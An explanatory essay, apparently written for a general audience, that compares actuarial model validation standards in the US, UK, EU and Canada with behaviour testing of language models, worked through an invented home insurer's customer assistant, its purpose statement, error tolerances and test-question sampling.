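# What actuarial model validation standards could teach language model behaviour testing

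## What actuaries mean by model validation, and what is tested in a language model

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, mostly for insurers and pension schemes. They work out the premium for a policy, the money an insurer should hold to cover claims it has not yet paid, and whether a pension fund can pay the pensions it has promised. They do nearly all of this with models, and people may discover that a model is bad only years later, when the money runs short. So the profession and its regulators have written down how an actuary should check a model before anyone relies on it, a process they call model validation.

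People who build or buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. They mainly check these models with behaviour tests, each of which is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. Suppose a home insurer wants to put an assistant on its website to answer policyholders' questions about their cover. A policyholder asks whether the policy pays for a carpet ruined by a leaking washing machine, and the assistant replies in a few sentences. Some of the checks actuaries run on their own models would help this insurer, but others cannot work on a language model, partly because it is a different kind of model.

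### A reserving model in three parts

Take the same insurer's reserve, the money it sets aside for damage that has already happened but that it has not finished paying for. At the end of 2025 its actuary has this record of total payments so far, in millions of pounds:

| Year of damage | Paid by the end of that year | Paid by one year later | Paid by two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
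| 2024 | 5.0 | 7.5 | |
| 2025 | 6.0 | | |

The chain ladder, a common method, applies the payment pattern of older years to newer ones. For claims from 2023 and 2024 together, total payments grew from 9.0 to 13.5 in the second year, a factor of 1.5. For claims from 2023, they grew from 6.0 to 6.6 in the third year, a factor of 1.1. The actuary assumes that nothing remains to pay after the third year. Claims from 2024 should therefore end at 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.25, and claims from 2025 at 6.0 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 9.9, a total of 18.15. The insurer has already paid 13.5, so the reserve is 4.65 million pounds.

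*Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP No. 56), the Actuarial Standards Board's American standard on modelling, divides a model into three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions, here the table of payments and the belief that the old pattern will hold. The processing component turns input into output, here through a few multiplications. The results component translates the output into useful business information, such as advice to the finance director to hold 4.65 million, with an explanation of how far off that figure might be.

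The arithmetic is easy to check, but the assumptions can still be wrong. Suppose the claims department hired more staff in 2025 and began paying faster. The 6.0 million then includes payments that would previously have been made in 2026, so the factor of 1.5 is too high for that year and the reserve is too large, even though every formula is right. Actuaries call this model risk. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets actuarial standards in the UK, defines it in its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) on models to include implementation errors as well as assumptions that nobody can rigorously justify or that fail in a particular context. The Actuarial Standards Board defines it more broadly, to cover harm from relying on a model that represents its subject badly or from misusing or misinterpreting a model. For example, a colleague in pricing who took the 9.9 million as a forecast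 of next year's claims would be misusing a sound model.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council defines validation as "verifying that a model is performing as expected and is fit for purpose". A reserving model could perform exactly as expected and still be unfit for setting premiums. In the US, the Actuarial Standards Board uses the term more narrowly. It separates model testing, such as checking formulas and tracing inputs back to their source, from output validation, which checks whether the output resembles the thing modelled. The broader British definition suits language models better, because an insurer has to decide whether to let policyholders rely on its assistant, and no single test is enough to decide that.

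### Who issued the standards, and whom they bind

ASOP No. 56 grew out of actuaries' need to rely on specialised work by other professions, a problem that a buyer of language models would recognise. In the late 1990s, American insurers were setting premiums with earthquake and hurricane models that depended on such work. The Actuarial Standards Board approved a standard for that situation in June 2000, limited to property and casualty insurance. Work on a wider standard began in 2010, first for life insurance, as the results of actuarial models began to appear in financial statements. After a discussion draft, four exposure drafts and 158 comment letters, the board adopted the wider standard as ASOP No. 56 in December 2019. It applies to work from 1 October 2020.

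Members of the US actuarial organisations have to follow the standard when they perform actuarial services in the United States, and a breach exposes them to professional discipline. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013) defines the words that determine how strictly they are bound. "Must" means that the board expects no reasonable alternative. "Should" marks the normal practice, from which actuaries can depart on professional judgement if they disclose it. "Should consider" requires actuaries only to think about a step, so they still comply if they then decide against it. "May" marks an optional step that is reasonable in many circumstances.

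ASOP No. 56 is less strict than a newcomer might expect. The word "must" does not appear in its section of recommended practices. An actuary "should" validate the output, but the list of ways to do so begins with "may include". An actuary "may consider" a review by another professional and "should consider" preparing documentation, so an actuary could skip the review, and skip the documentation after considering it, without departing from the standard. An actuarial report should still disclose the model's intended purpose and its material weaknesses. All of this applies only if the actuary judges that reliance on the output has a material effect for the person relying on it.

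The core British requirements are more binding. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Standard 100* (*TAS 100*, 2023) applies to every member of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries who does technical actuarial work within its geographic scope. Its fifth principle requires practitioners to ensure that their models are "fit for purpose and subject to sufficient controls and testing". The application statements under the principles are worded with "should", and actuaries must justify any material departure from them. The FRC calls its October 2024 guidance "persuasive not prescriptive", and much of it consists of things that practitioners "may wish to" do. The standard therefore mandates the result but leaves how much testing is sufficient to judgement.

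Solvency II, the EU's regime for supervising insurers, is law. According to *What are internal models?*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, an insurer can calculate its required capital with an internal model, one fitted to its own risks, if its supervisor approves the model and any major change to it. Under Article 124 of the directive, which appears in EIOPA's *Validation standards*, insurers "shall have a regular cycle of model validation", and the cycle has to include a comparison of results with experience. The detailed rules in EIOPA's *Validation tools* also use "shall" throughout. These duties fall on the company, whoever it employs. Strict rules make sense because an insurer that underestimates its risks with its own model is required to hold less capital. An amended framework takes effect on 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA (2026).

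The International Actuarial Association (IAA), whose members are national associations, has no direct authority over individual actuaries. It announced three papers on artificial intelligence in *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice*. One of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025), is relevant to the question of scope below, but it is purely educational and nobody has to comply with it.

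### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights until the function predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and gives useful answers. The developer does not write rules for individual subjects, such as washing machines.

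When the policyholder asks about the carpet, the function takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then samples one token, which means picking it at random, weighted by those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. Before each pick, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

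Suppose a model's answer so far is "Damage from a leaking washing machine is", and only three next words are possible: "covered" with probability 0.7, "usually" with 0.2 and "not" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Roughly one policyholder in fifty would still read a reply that starts with the opposite answer. A lower temperature makes replies more uniform but no more correct, because it makes the most probable word come up more often even when that word is wrong.

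The policyholder's question is only part of what the model receives. The insurer puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions to answer only questions about home insurance, quote the policy, and send complaints to a person. The assistant may also have tools. To use one, the model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. One tool might search the policy wording, and another might look up which optional cover this customer bought. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, which the customer may never see, before they reply.

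The International Actuarial Association uses the OECD's distinction between an AI model, which draws inferences from input, and an AI system, which includes the model and everything built around it. Policyholders deal with the system. If the search tool fetches last year's policy wording, even a faultless model will give a wrong answer, and testing the model alone would not catch the error.

The three components of a model in ASOP No. 56 fit the assistant loosely. The input is the prompt, question and search results, the processing is done by the network and the sampling, and the result is the reply. But an actuary can point to the factor of 1.5 in the reserving model and argue about it, whereas the assistant's equivalent is somewhere among billions of weights, none of which a reviewer could defend or attack on its own. The results component differs too, because the assistant's reply goes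 to the policyholder without the review an actuary gives a reserve figure before it reaches the finance director.

The closest parallel to the assistant in the actuarial documents is a worked example from the FRC, in which a consulting firm builds a tool for pension trustees, employers and investment managers to run themselves. These users typically have no actuarial expertise. They choose inputs such as inflation and asset returns, and can rely on the output for any valid set of inputs. A valid set of inputs for the tool is a handful of numbers, whereas anything a customer can type is a valid input for the assistant.

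### Behaviour tests, benchmarks and judges

A behaviour test for the assistant might consist of 200 questions about the home policy, with answers that experienced claims handlers have agreed on. The tester puts each question to the assistant, scores the replies and reports the share that were right. A benchmark is a behaviour test that many people run on many models, with fixed questions and scoring so that the results are comparable. A benchmark of general reasoning could help the insurer choose between two suppliers, but it will not cover this insurer's exclusion for gradual leaks.

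Scoring is easy when the right answer is a number or a letter, but the assistant replies in prose, and two correct replies may share hardly any words. People can grade these replies, but slowly and at some expense, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reply and either a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a grade. It makes errors of its own, and they may be the same errors the model under test makes, particularly if both come from one developer. In an FRC worked example on machine learning, the practitioner uses various techniques to explain a complex pricing model, and treats those techniques as models too, with limitations to weigh. Testers have at least as much reason to weigh the limitations of a judge.

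A test score can support a validation but cannot replace it. If the assistant gets 94 per cent of the 200 questions right, it gets twelve wrong. Whether the insurer can accept those errors depends on what the assistant said and how people would have acted on it.

### Whether a language model counts as a model at all

Regulators and professional bodies do not agree on whether a system like the assistant falls under standards for models in the first place.

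The FRC's requirements cover AI if it meets the definition of a model and someone uses it in technical actuarial work. The definition allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so they can be prose. It also requires a specification that describes the inputs, the matters to represent and the relationships between them. The reserving model's specification would fit on half a page. The developer of a language model specifies a training procedure, and the relationships come out of the training, so a strict reader could argue that no such specification exists. The FRC does not appear to read its own definition that strictly, since its example about a neural network for claims reserves mentions that actuarial work with generative AI may need different governance steps. The assistant probably falls outside the requirements anyway, because telling a customer what a policy covers is hardly technical actuarial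 work. An actuary's use of a language model to sort claims files for a reserve estimate comes much closer to meeting that condition.

The International Actuarial Association uses a definition that is almost word for word the British one, and says it is "clear" that AI models fall within it. A page later it concedes that some AI systems will not fit the definition, but suggests that actuaries could still consult the model governance framework for good practice. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the association is distinguishing between a model and a system.

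American bank supervisors, by contrast, exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools) from their guidance on model risk, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The exclusion is in a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which three agencies issued jointly and which replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The supervisors' guidance is not an actuarial standard, but it has shaped insurers' practice. The International Actuarial Association notes that many financial firms, including insurers, adopted or adapted SR 11-7.

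The exclusion's practical effect is smaller than it looks. The main text already limits the word "model" to complex quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a paragraph of text is not a quantitative estimate. The Federal Reserve also states that the guidance is unenforceable and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Under the footnote, banks must still check their chatbots, using controls they choose through their own risk management. Still, novelty is an odd reason for an exclusion, because validators have most to find out about new kinds of model. A more persuasive reason would be that the agencies do not yet know which procedures work on this kind. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, the three agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

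Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has made no such exception, and its rule applies directly to insurers. *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions; the 2017 version covered only deposit-takers. Its definition of a model names AI and machine learning methods, lists the same three components as the American standard, and requires only that a model process input data into results. During the consultation, firms asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents or drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. Munipalle's letter accompanying the guideline offered no exemption and left the answer to each firm's own risk rating. Asked how expectations differ for generative AI, OSFI replied that the principles "do not vary based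 on the algorithmic approach to modeling".

A Canadian insurer would therefore have to rate the assistant's risk, and could exempt it from the full set of controls only if the risk were negligible. The rating may be difficult because OSFI defines model risk by the damage to the institution, whether financial, operational or reputational. If the assistant is wrong about the carpet and a policyholder never makes a valid claim as a result, the error costs the insurer nothing and saves it money in the short run. The harm to the policyholder enters the rating through "customer impacts", one item in a list of qualitative factors.

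Canadian actuaries may soon have their own rules on the use of AI. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), a notice of intent published on 26 May, outlines possible revisions and includes a request for comments.

ASOP No. 56 defines a model in a way that allows for non-quantitative concepts and qualitative output, so a language model could plausibly fit. But the standard applies to actuaries performing actuarial services, so it does not bind the insurer's software team if that team builds the assistant. The team can still borrow the procedures, though the Actuarial Standards Board advises people who are not actuaries to consider consulting a qualified actuary before using its standards.

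## Stating what the model is for and how much testing that use needs

The chain ladder gave the home insurer a reserve of 4.65 million pounds. The finance director needs one total for the accounts, so a model that combines all claims is enough. The pricing team wants to know whether leaking washing machines cost more than burst pipes, and they can't use the same model for this because its data doesn't separate the two. Actuaries therefore begin a validation by establishing what the model is for and who will rely on it, because they need to know this to judge which errors matter.

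### Purpose and user in the actuarial standards

The Actuarial Standards Board defines a model's intended purpose as the goal or question it addresses "within the context of the assignment", and the intended user as anyone the actuary identifies as able to rely on the output. Both depend on the assignment rather than the software. When a colleague uses the same spreadsheet for another assignment, it has a new purpose, and someone has to reassess whether it is suitable.

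Section 3.1 of ASOP No. 56 sets out different duties depending on the actuary's role. An actuary who designs or modifies a model should confirm that it can serve its intended purpose, considering how detailed it is, which dependencies it accounts for and whether it can show how volatile the result might be. An actuary who selects or reviews a model should confirm that it reasonably meets that purpose. An actuary who uses a model should make reasonable efforts to confirm that its structure, data, assumptions, controls and testing are consistent with that purpose.

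The board is more specific about structure. It asks the actuary to consider which contract provisions are material enough to include, whether the form of the model is right (the question may call for a range of random outcomes rather than a single projection), and whether inputs can be grouped and still give reasonable output. The actuary also considers whether the model overfits, matching the data used to build it so closely that it predicts other data much worse, and whether it represents the choices open to people, such as a policyholder's right to cash in a life policy early. The actuary can't settle any of these questions without knowing the model's purpose. For example, early surrenders may hardly affect next month's death claims but could dominate a twenty-year cash forecast.

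The fourth draft of the standard had a passage on margins, which are deliberate additions for caution, but the board deleted it because some purposes require margins and others rule them out. An actuary might add 10 per cent to the reserve and report about 5.1 million pounds to someone who wants a cautious figure. The same addition would be an error in a figure for a buyer negotiating a price for the whole insurer, who would want the best estimate.

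Among common model risks, the FRC distinguishes misuse, such as entering an input wrongly, from misapplication, which is using a model in circumstances nobody intended, such as for another product, another market or a longer time horizon. To avoid misapplication, practitioners may wish to find out which countries, products and customers the model was designed for, under what conditions it performs reliably, and how much its potential users know. Users' knowledge matters a great deal for an assistant. A finance director who receives an absurd reserve will probably query it, but a policyholder who has never read the policy cannot tell that the assistant has invented a clause.

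Firms use models beyond their original purpose, and the standards allow this. The Federal Reserve warns that doing so adds uncertainty and risk, and that even a sound model can carry high risk if misapplied. It advises firms to analyse the new use and its limitations and to review whether existing controls are still adequate.

### How much testing a use deserves

A large insurer runs too many models to examine each one exhaustively. The Federal Reserve's approach is to set priorities by rating each model's materiality on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output carries in the firm's decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose covers what the model is used for and how important that use is, and a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that does not. Either factor can be enough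 to require rigorous oversight, so a model that affects only a small portfolio may still need it if its purpose is serious. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do no more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

The FRC illustrates the same idea as a sliding scale and describes both ends.

| | Very low risk model | Very high risk model |
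|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Reference, owner, purpose and risk assessment | The same |
| Documentation | Purpose, roles, versions and limitations, with a description of the method and instructions | Purpose, roles, versions and limitations, with full methodology, a technical specification and a user guide |
| Success criteria | None | Defined to suit the model |
| Controls | A checklist, with one person doing and another reviewing | A documented framework of risks and controls, with evidence of completion |
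| Changes | The owner authorises them once someone has recorded and tested them | Set triggers, validation of material changes and formal approval |
| Validation | Review by the model's owner | Maximum independence, a full suite of tests and a report to senior management |
| Monitoring | Incidents only | Success criteria, risk measurements and change triggers |

Even the most trivial model stays on the inventory with a stated purpose and a risk assessment. Without that entry, nobody would notice when its use grew. Models rated low-risk otherwise get very little review, since their owners check them themselves, so it is very important that the rating is right.

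The rating depends on whose decisions count. Under the FRC's October 2025 guidance on proportionality, a matter is material if it could influence a significant or relevant decision by an intended user. In one of its scenarios, 30 employees join a large pension scheme with special benefits. The method for these 30 is likely to be immaterial in a valuation of the whole scheme, and the report might leave out the details. The same method is material when the trustees decide how much to pay one of the 30 who transfers out. In another scenario, an actuary recommends changes to thousands of bonus rates on life policies. Many of the changes are trivial for the insurer but could matter to individual policyholders, so the actuary cannot reasonably treat the advice as immaterial. The actuary can still group the changes into broad tranches and keep the fuller justifications for the largest.

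This difference in viewpoint would decide how the insurer rates its assistant. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises cover ten times a month, and the insurer honours each promise at a cost of £3,000. For a large insurer, £30,000 a month is a small sum, so the assistant might rank low on the Federal Reserve's measure of exposure, even if the guidance did not exclude generative AI. But if the insurer refuses to pay, a policyholder who has already hired a builder loses £3,000. The FRC's test gives the better rating here, because the policyholder is the intended user and the reply influenced their decision to hire the builder.

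### Why nobody can ask whether a general-purpose model is fit for purpose

The company that supplies the insurer's language model may sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and game studios, so a validator can only judge whether it is fit for a particular use. A purpose as broad as "answering questions helpfully" would satisfy the American definition, which allows a purpose to be "generalized", but a validator could not use that purpose to decide which contract provisions are material or how much detail is enough.

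Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why general-purpose models are harder to test than models trained for one task. With a single-task model, the tester knows what to measure, can define the range of inputs, and can expect another tester to reproduce the result. When a model is trained to predict the next word, there is no obvious target to measure, so testers measure general abilities such as reasoning instead. The researchers think the link between those abilities and performance on a real task is often tenuous.

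The time and money needed to build a model used to act as a safeguard too. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of AI in policing, points out that a narrow system is slow and expensive to build. Its builders have to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors, and most of that work doubles as a safety check. With a general-purpose model, a new use takes only a new prompt, so a manager can extend the assistant to motor claims in a morning by changing one sentence in the system prompt. Actuaries still have some of the same protection, because a team that wants to extend the chain ladder to motor claims must first gather several years of motor payments, which gives somebody time to object.

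*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) takes the opposite view, that evaluations should measure generality itself. It defines generality as the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks, and argues that this is measurable and matters for deployment. A good measure of generality would help the insurer choose between suppliers, because a model that does badly whenever the task changes is a poor choice for any use. It would not settle whether to put the assistant on the website, because a model could be dependable on 990 tasks out of 1,000 and questions about exclusions in home policies could be among the other ten.

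### Testing the use, the capability or the risk class

If the model as a whole has no purpose to be fit for, the validator can examine each individual use instead, which is the option closest to actuarial practice. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and their impact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that evaluation has to be based on the actual deployment, because evidence about one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that a model appearing fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on the people affected and the decision at stake. Under this approach, the insurer would validate the assistant, meaning the model together with its instructions, search tools and policy wording, for one stated purpose.

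Relins and Birks doubt that this works. They argue that the model's unbounded scope and open-ended output carry over into every tool built on it, so tailored packaging only makes the product look narrow. They are right about scope, since a customer can still ask the insurer's assistant for tax advice and may well get it. Their argument is weaker on accuracy. They have in mind tasks such as triaging a safeguarding referral, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. But a home policy usually settles whether a ruined carpet is covered, so experienced claims handlers can agree on the right reply, and a tester can check the assistant's answer against it.

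Validating each use misses uses that nobody has declared, such as a claims handler pasting a customer's letter into a chatbot, because they aren't in any inventory. It can also miss a fault that several uses share. If an insurer builds twenty tools on one model and tests them separately, a single weakness could look minor in every test and still affect all twenty on the same day. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess this kind of aggregate risk for ordinary models, and the same reasoning applies to a shared language model.

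Developers of the most advanced models instead draw up a list of dangerous capabilities and test for those, whatever the customer plans to do with the model. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, rates the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without human direction at each stage. A model with this rating needs stronger safeguards whether or not any customer intends an attack, which makes the method useful against people who would lie in a purpose statement.

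A model could fall below every threshold on a capability list and still wrongly tell policyholders that their cover includes gradual leaks, because the list does not cover that kind of error. The list also changes. Two weeks before the Astra rating, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as Astra neared the critical threshold. The rating also depends partly on what somebody connects to the model, since the definition includes "the right tools and access". The assistant has two search tools, which is very different from the set-up behind the rating.

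The EU's AI Act sorts uses into risk classes. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and transparency duties on some others, and leaves the rest unregulated, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, by their capabilities rather than their uses. The duties for the listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027.

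The Act also relies heavily on intended purpose, but it takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, whereas an actuary takes it from the assignment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes the uses it excludes. This is a sensible way to deal with vendors who market a model for every use but accept no responsibility for how it is used, although it governs what the provider writes and not what customers do.

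If the insurer sold policies in the EU, the assistant would almost certainly not be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the insurance entry to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. They exclude home insurance and systems that check whether a health claim is valid under the policy. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary of European actuaries' response, also presents the treatment of life and health pricing models as the reason the guidelines matter. The insurer would mainly have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026 (The Watcher Post, *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza*, 2026). A system could therefore misinform thousands of people about their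 home cover without being subject to any of the Act's high-risk requirements. Even firms with high-risk systems are still waiting for most of the detail. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

The methods also differ in how they treat a use beyond the approved purpose. Suppose the insurer bought the assistant from a supplier and later used it to assess applicants for life insurance. Under the Act, that change of purpose would make the system high-risk and could give the insurer the legal duties of a provider. Extending the assistant from home to motor policies would not change its status under the Act, since both uses are outside the high-risk class. A capability rating would stay the same in either case. Only validation by use would require a new assessment for the motor extension,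 and only if somebody reported the change. The insurer has to rely mostly on validation by use, because the other methods never examine what the assistant tells people about their policies.

### A purpose statement for the insurer's assistant

The assistant is an invented example, and so are all its figures. It belongs to a far larger insurer than the small numbers in the reserving table would suggest, and it handles a million conversations a month. The board has one firm demand, that it must never promise cover that the policy lacks. The purpose statement might read:

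> The assistant tells our current home insurance policyholders what their policy covers, excludes and limits. It answers from the wording and optional cover that apply to the person asking, and quotes the relevant clause. If the wording does not settle the question, it passes the conversation to a member of staff.

The intended users are current policyholders. They have no insurance training, and some will be writing during an emergency, such as water leaking through the ceiling. Claims handlers are not intended users, so a handler who wants to know what a policy covers has to read the policy instead of relying on the assistant's reply.

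The insurer excludes several uses: deciding or valuing a claim, advising anyone to buy or cancel a policy, answering questions about other kinds of insurance, and handling complaints. Exclusions in an actuarial report are written for professionals, who are expected to follow them, but customers using the assistant will never see the purpose statement. An exclusion therefore has an effect only if the assistant declines the question or hands it over, so the tests have to cover every excluded use.

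The worst outcome is a false promise of cover that somebody acts on, by hiring a builder or declining optional cover they needed. The second worst is a false denial of cover that stops a policyholder from making a valid claim. False denials are harder to detect because nobody complains about a claim they did not know they had.

No finite number of tests can show that the assistant will never make a false promise, but the FRC's guidance suggests a way to handle such demands. A firm states its attitude to a risk in words, such as "no appetite", and then applies it through measurable tolerances and triggers. Here, the board's "never" is a statement of appetite, and the pass criteria are the tolerances.

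| What the assistant does wrong | Highest acceptable rate | Cases in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Promises cover that the policy lacks | 1 in 100,000 conversations | 10 |
| Denies cover that the policy provides | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Answers an excluded question | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hands over a question that the wording settles | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

The criteria limit handovers because an assistant that passed every question to staff would meet all the other criteria and be useless. The limit on false denials is looser than the limit on false promises only because every reply that denies cover must also tell the customer that they can still claim and that a person will decide. If the insurer dropped this statement from the replies, it would have to tighten the limit. False denials save the insurer money, but that is no reason to tolerate more of them.

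The insurer should set these figures before it sees any test results, or the team that built the assistant will be tempted to set each limit just above the assistant's score. The insurer should also decide what happens when the assistant fails in use. In this example, staff contact the customer after every confirmed false promise. If there are more than ten in a month, the insurer suspends the assistant's answers about cover until someone has found the cause.

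Because a wrong answer can seriously harm a policyholder, the insurer places the assistant at the very high end of the FRC's scale. That commits the insurer to independent validation, a full suite of tests and formal approval of changes. If a manager later wants claims handlers to paste the assistant's replies into decision letters, the manager would need a new statement and new pass criteria before the first letter went out, because the same software would have a new purpose and new users.

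## Choosing test questions and a way to score the answers

The purpose statement allows the assistant one false promise of cover in 100,000 conversations. To check whether the assistant stays within that limit, the insurer needs questions to ask it and a way to decide which answers are wrong. Most of the detailed rules actuaries have for choosing data also apply to choosing questions. Actuaries have less to offer on scoring, because a claim payment is a figure in a ledger and nobody has to judge whether it is correct.

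### Questions that suit the purpose

The Actuarial Standards Board devotes one sentence of its modelling standard to data, saying that the actuary should use data appropriate for the model's intended purpose. The Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (2016) defines appropriate data as suitable for the purpose of the analysis and relevant to the system or process under study. When choosing data, the actuary considers whether they are current, consistent and sufficient, what limitations they have, and the sampling method used to collect them. The actuary also weighs the benefit of better data against the difficulty of getting them.

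The board does not expect perfect data or require an audit. An actuary with flawed data can adjust them or widen the range of the estimate, and disclose the change. If the data are too poor for the job, the actuary should find others, do only the part of the job that the data support, or decline it. Likewise, somebody who has only a benchmark of general reasoning and has to say whether the assistant is safe for policyholders should find other test questions, report only what the benchmark supports, or decline the job.

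For the assistant, appropriate data means questions that policyholders really ask. The board tells actuaries setting assumptions to consider their own experience, modified to fit the circumstances, and to turn to other relevant experience, such as the industry's, if their own is missing or unreliable. The insurer's own experience is in its call transcripts and emails. It needs modifying because call handlers draw out the details before answering, whereas a policyholder using the assistant may type only "washer leaked carpet ruined am i covered". A test made of tidy questions would not show how the assistant handles such messages. The insurer should also remove names and addresses from the transcripts before using them.

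Even a large random sample can include too few questions on a rare but important topic. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is about subsidence, where the ground under a house sinks. A random sample of 1,000 questions should contain about ten on subsidence, but could easily contain five or fifteen. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) describes stratified sampling as a remedy. The tester divides the questions into groups, here by type of damage, and samples each group in proportion to its size, which guarantees ten questions on subsidence.

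A proportional sample would still include only ten subsidence questions, too few to give a good estimate of the error rate on a subject where a wrong answer could be very expensive. The insurer could instead test 100 subsidence questions and 900 others, then weight the results by how often policyholders ask each kind. If the assistant gets 20 of the 100 wrong and 18 of the 900, its raw error rate is 3.8 per cent. Because policyholders seldom ask about subsidence, they would see a lower rate of about 2.2 per cent (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%). The insurer should worry more about the 20 per cent error rate on subsidence.

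Stratification is harder here than in pricing because somebody has to read the customers' messages and sort them, whereas an actuary's policy records already have fields for postcode and building type. Past messages also contain few examples of the uses that the purpose statement excludes, such as advice on cancelling a policy, so the tester has to write questions for those.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

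Psychologists call a test's suitability its construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is named for. A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or, in this case, the ability to apply a home policy. Suppose the insurer calls its test "accuracy on cover", and "the policy pays" is the right answer to 180 of the 200 questions. An assistant that promised cover to everybody would score 90 per cent, despite having the fault the board most wants to prevent.

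*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Convergent validity requires that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together across many models. Discriminant validity requires that the correlations also distinguish that ability from others. If scores on the insurer's test tracked a general knowledge benchmark more closely than claims handlers' ratings of real replies, the test would mostly be measuring general knowledge. The insurer would need results from a fair number of models to see this, and it may have only three or four candidates.

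Published benchmarks often fall short on construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The search started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, selected the 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

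| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About one in eight of the reviewed benchmarks relied entirely on data that was readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate. In a sample of 46 articles that two experts each read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out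 benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

Official guidance now covers some of this. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and run from defining objectives and selecting benchmarks to reporting results. In July NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the guide, evaluators should settle three things before they test: why they are testing, what exactly they want to measure, and why the chosen questions measure it. An actuary would recognise this as stating the intended purpose first.

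The network's guide, though, is for people who use existing tests and doesn't explain how to build one. The insurer has to build its own because no public benchmark contains its policy wording. A second NIST draft, from August, comes closer to meeting that need. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments.

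### Keeping the questions out of the model

A pricing model with a separate rate for every street can overfit. It might set a very high premium for one street because two chance fires happened there in 2023. Actuaries detect overfitting with hold-out data. They build the model without the 2024 claims, then check its predictions against them. Holding back the most recent period also shows whether an old pattern has stopped applying.

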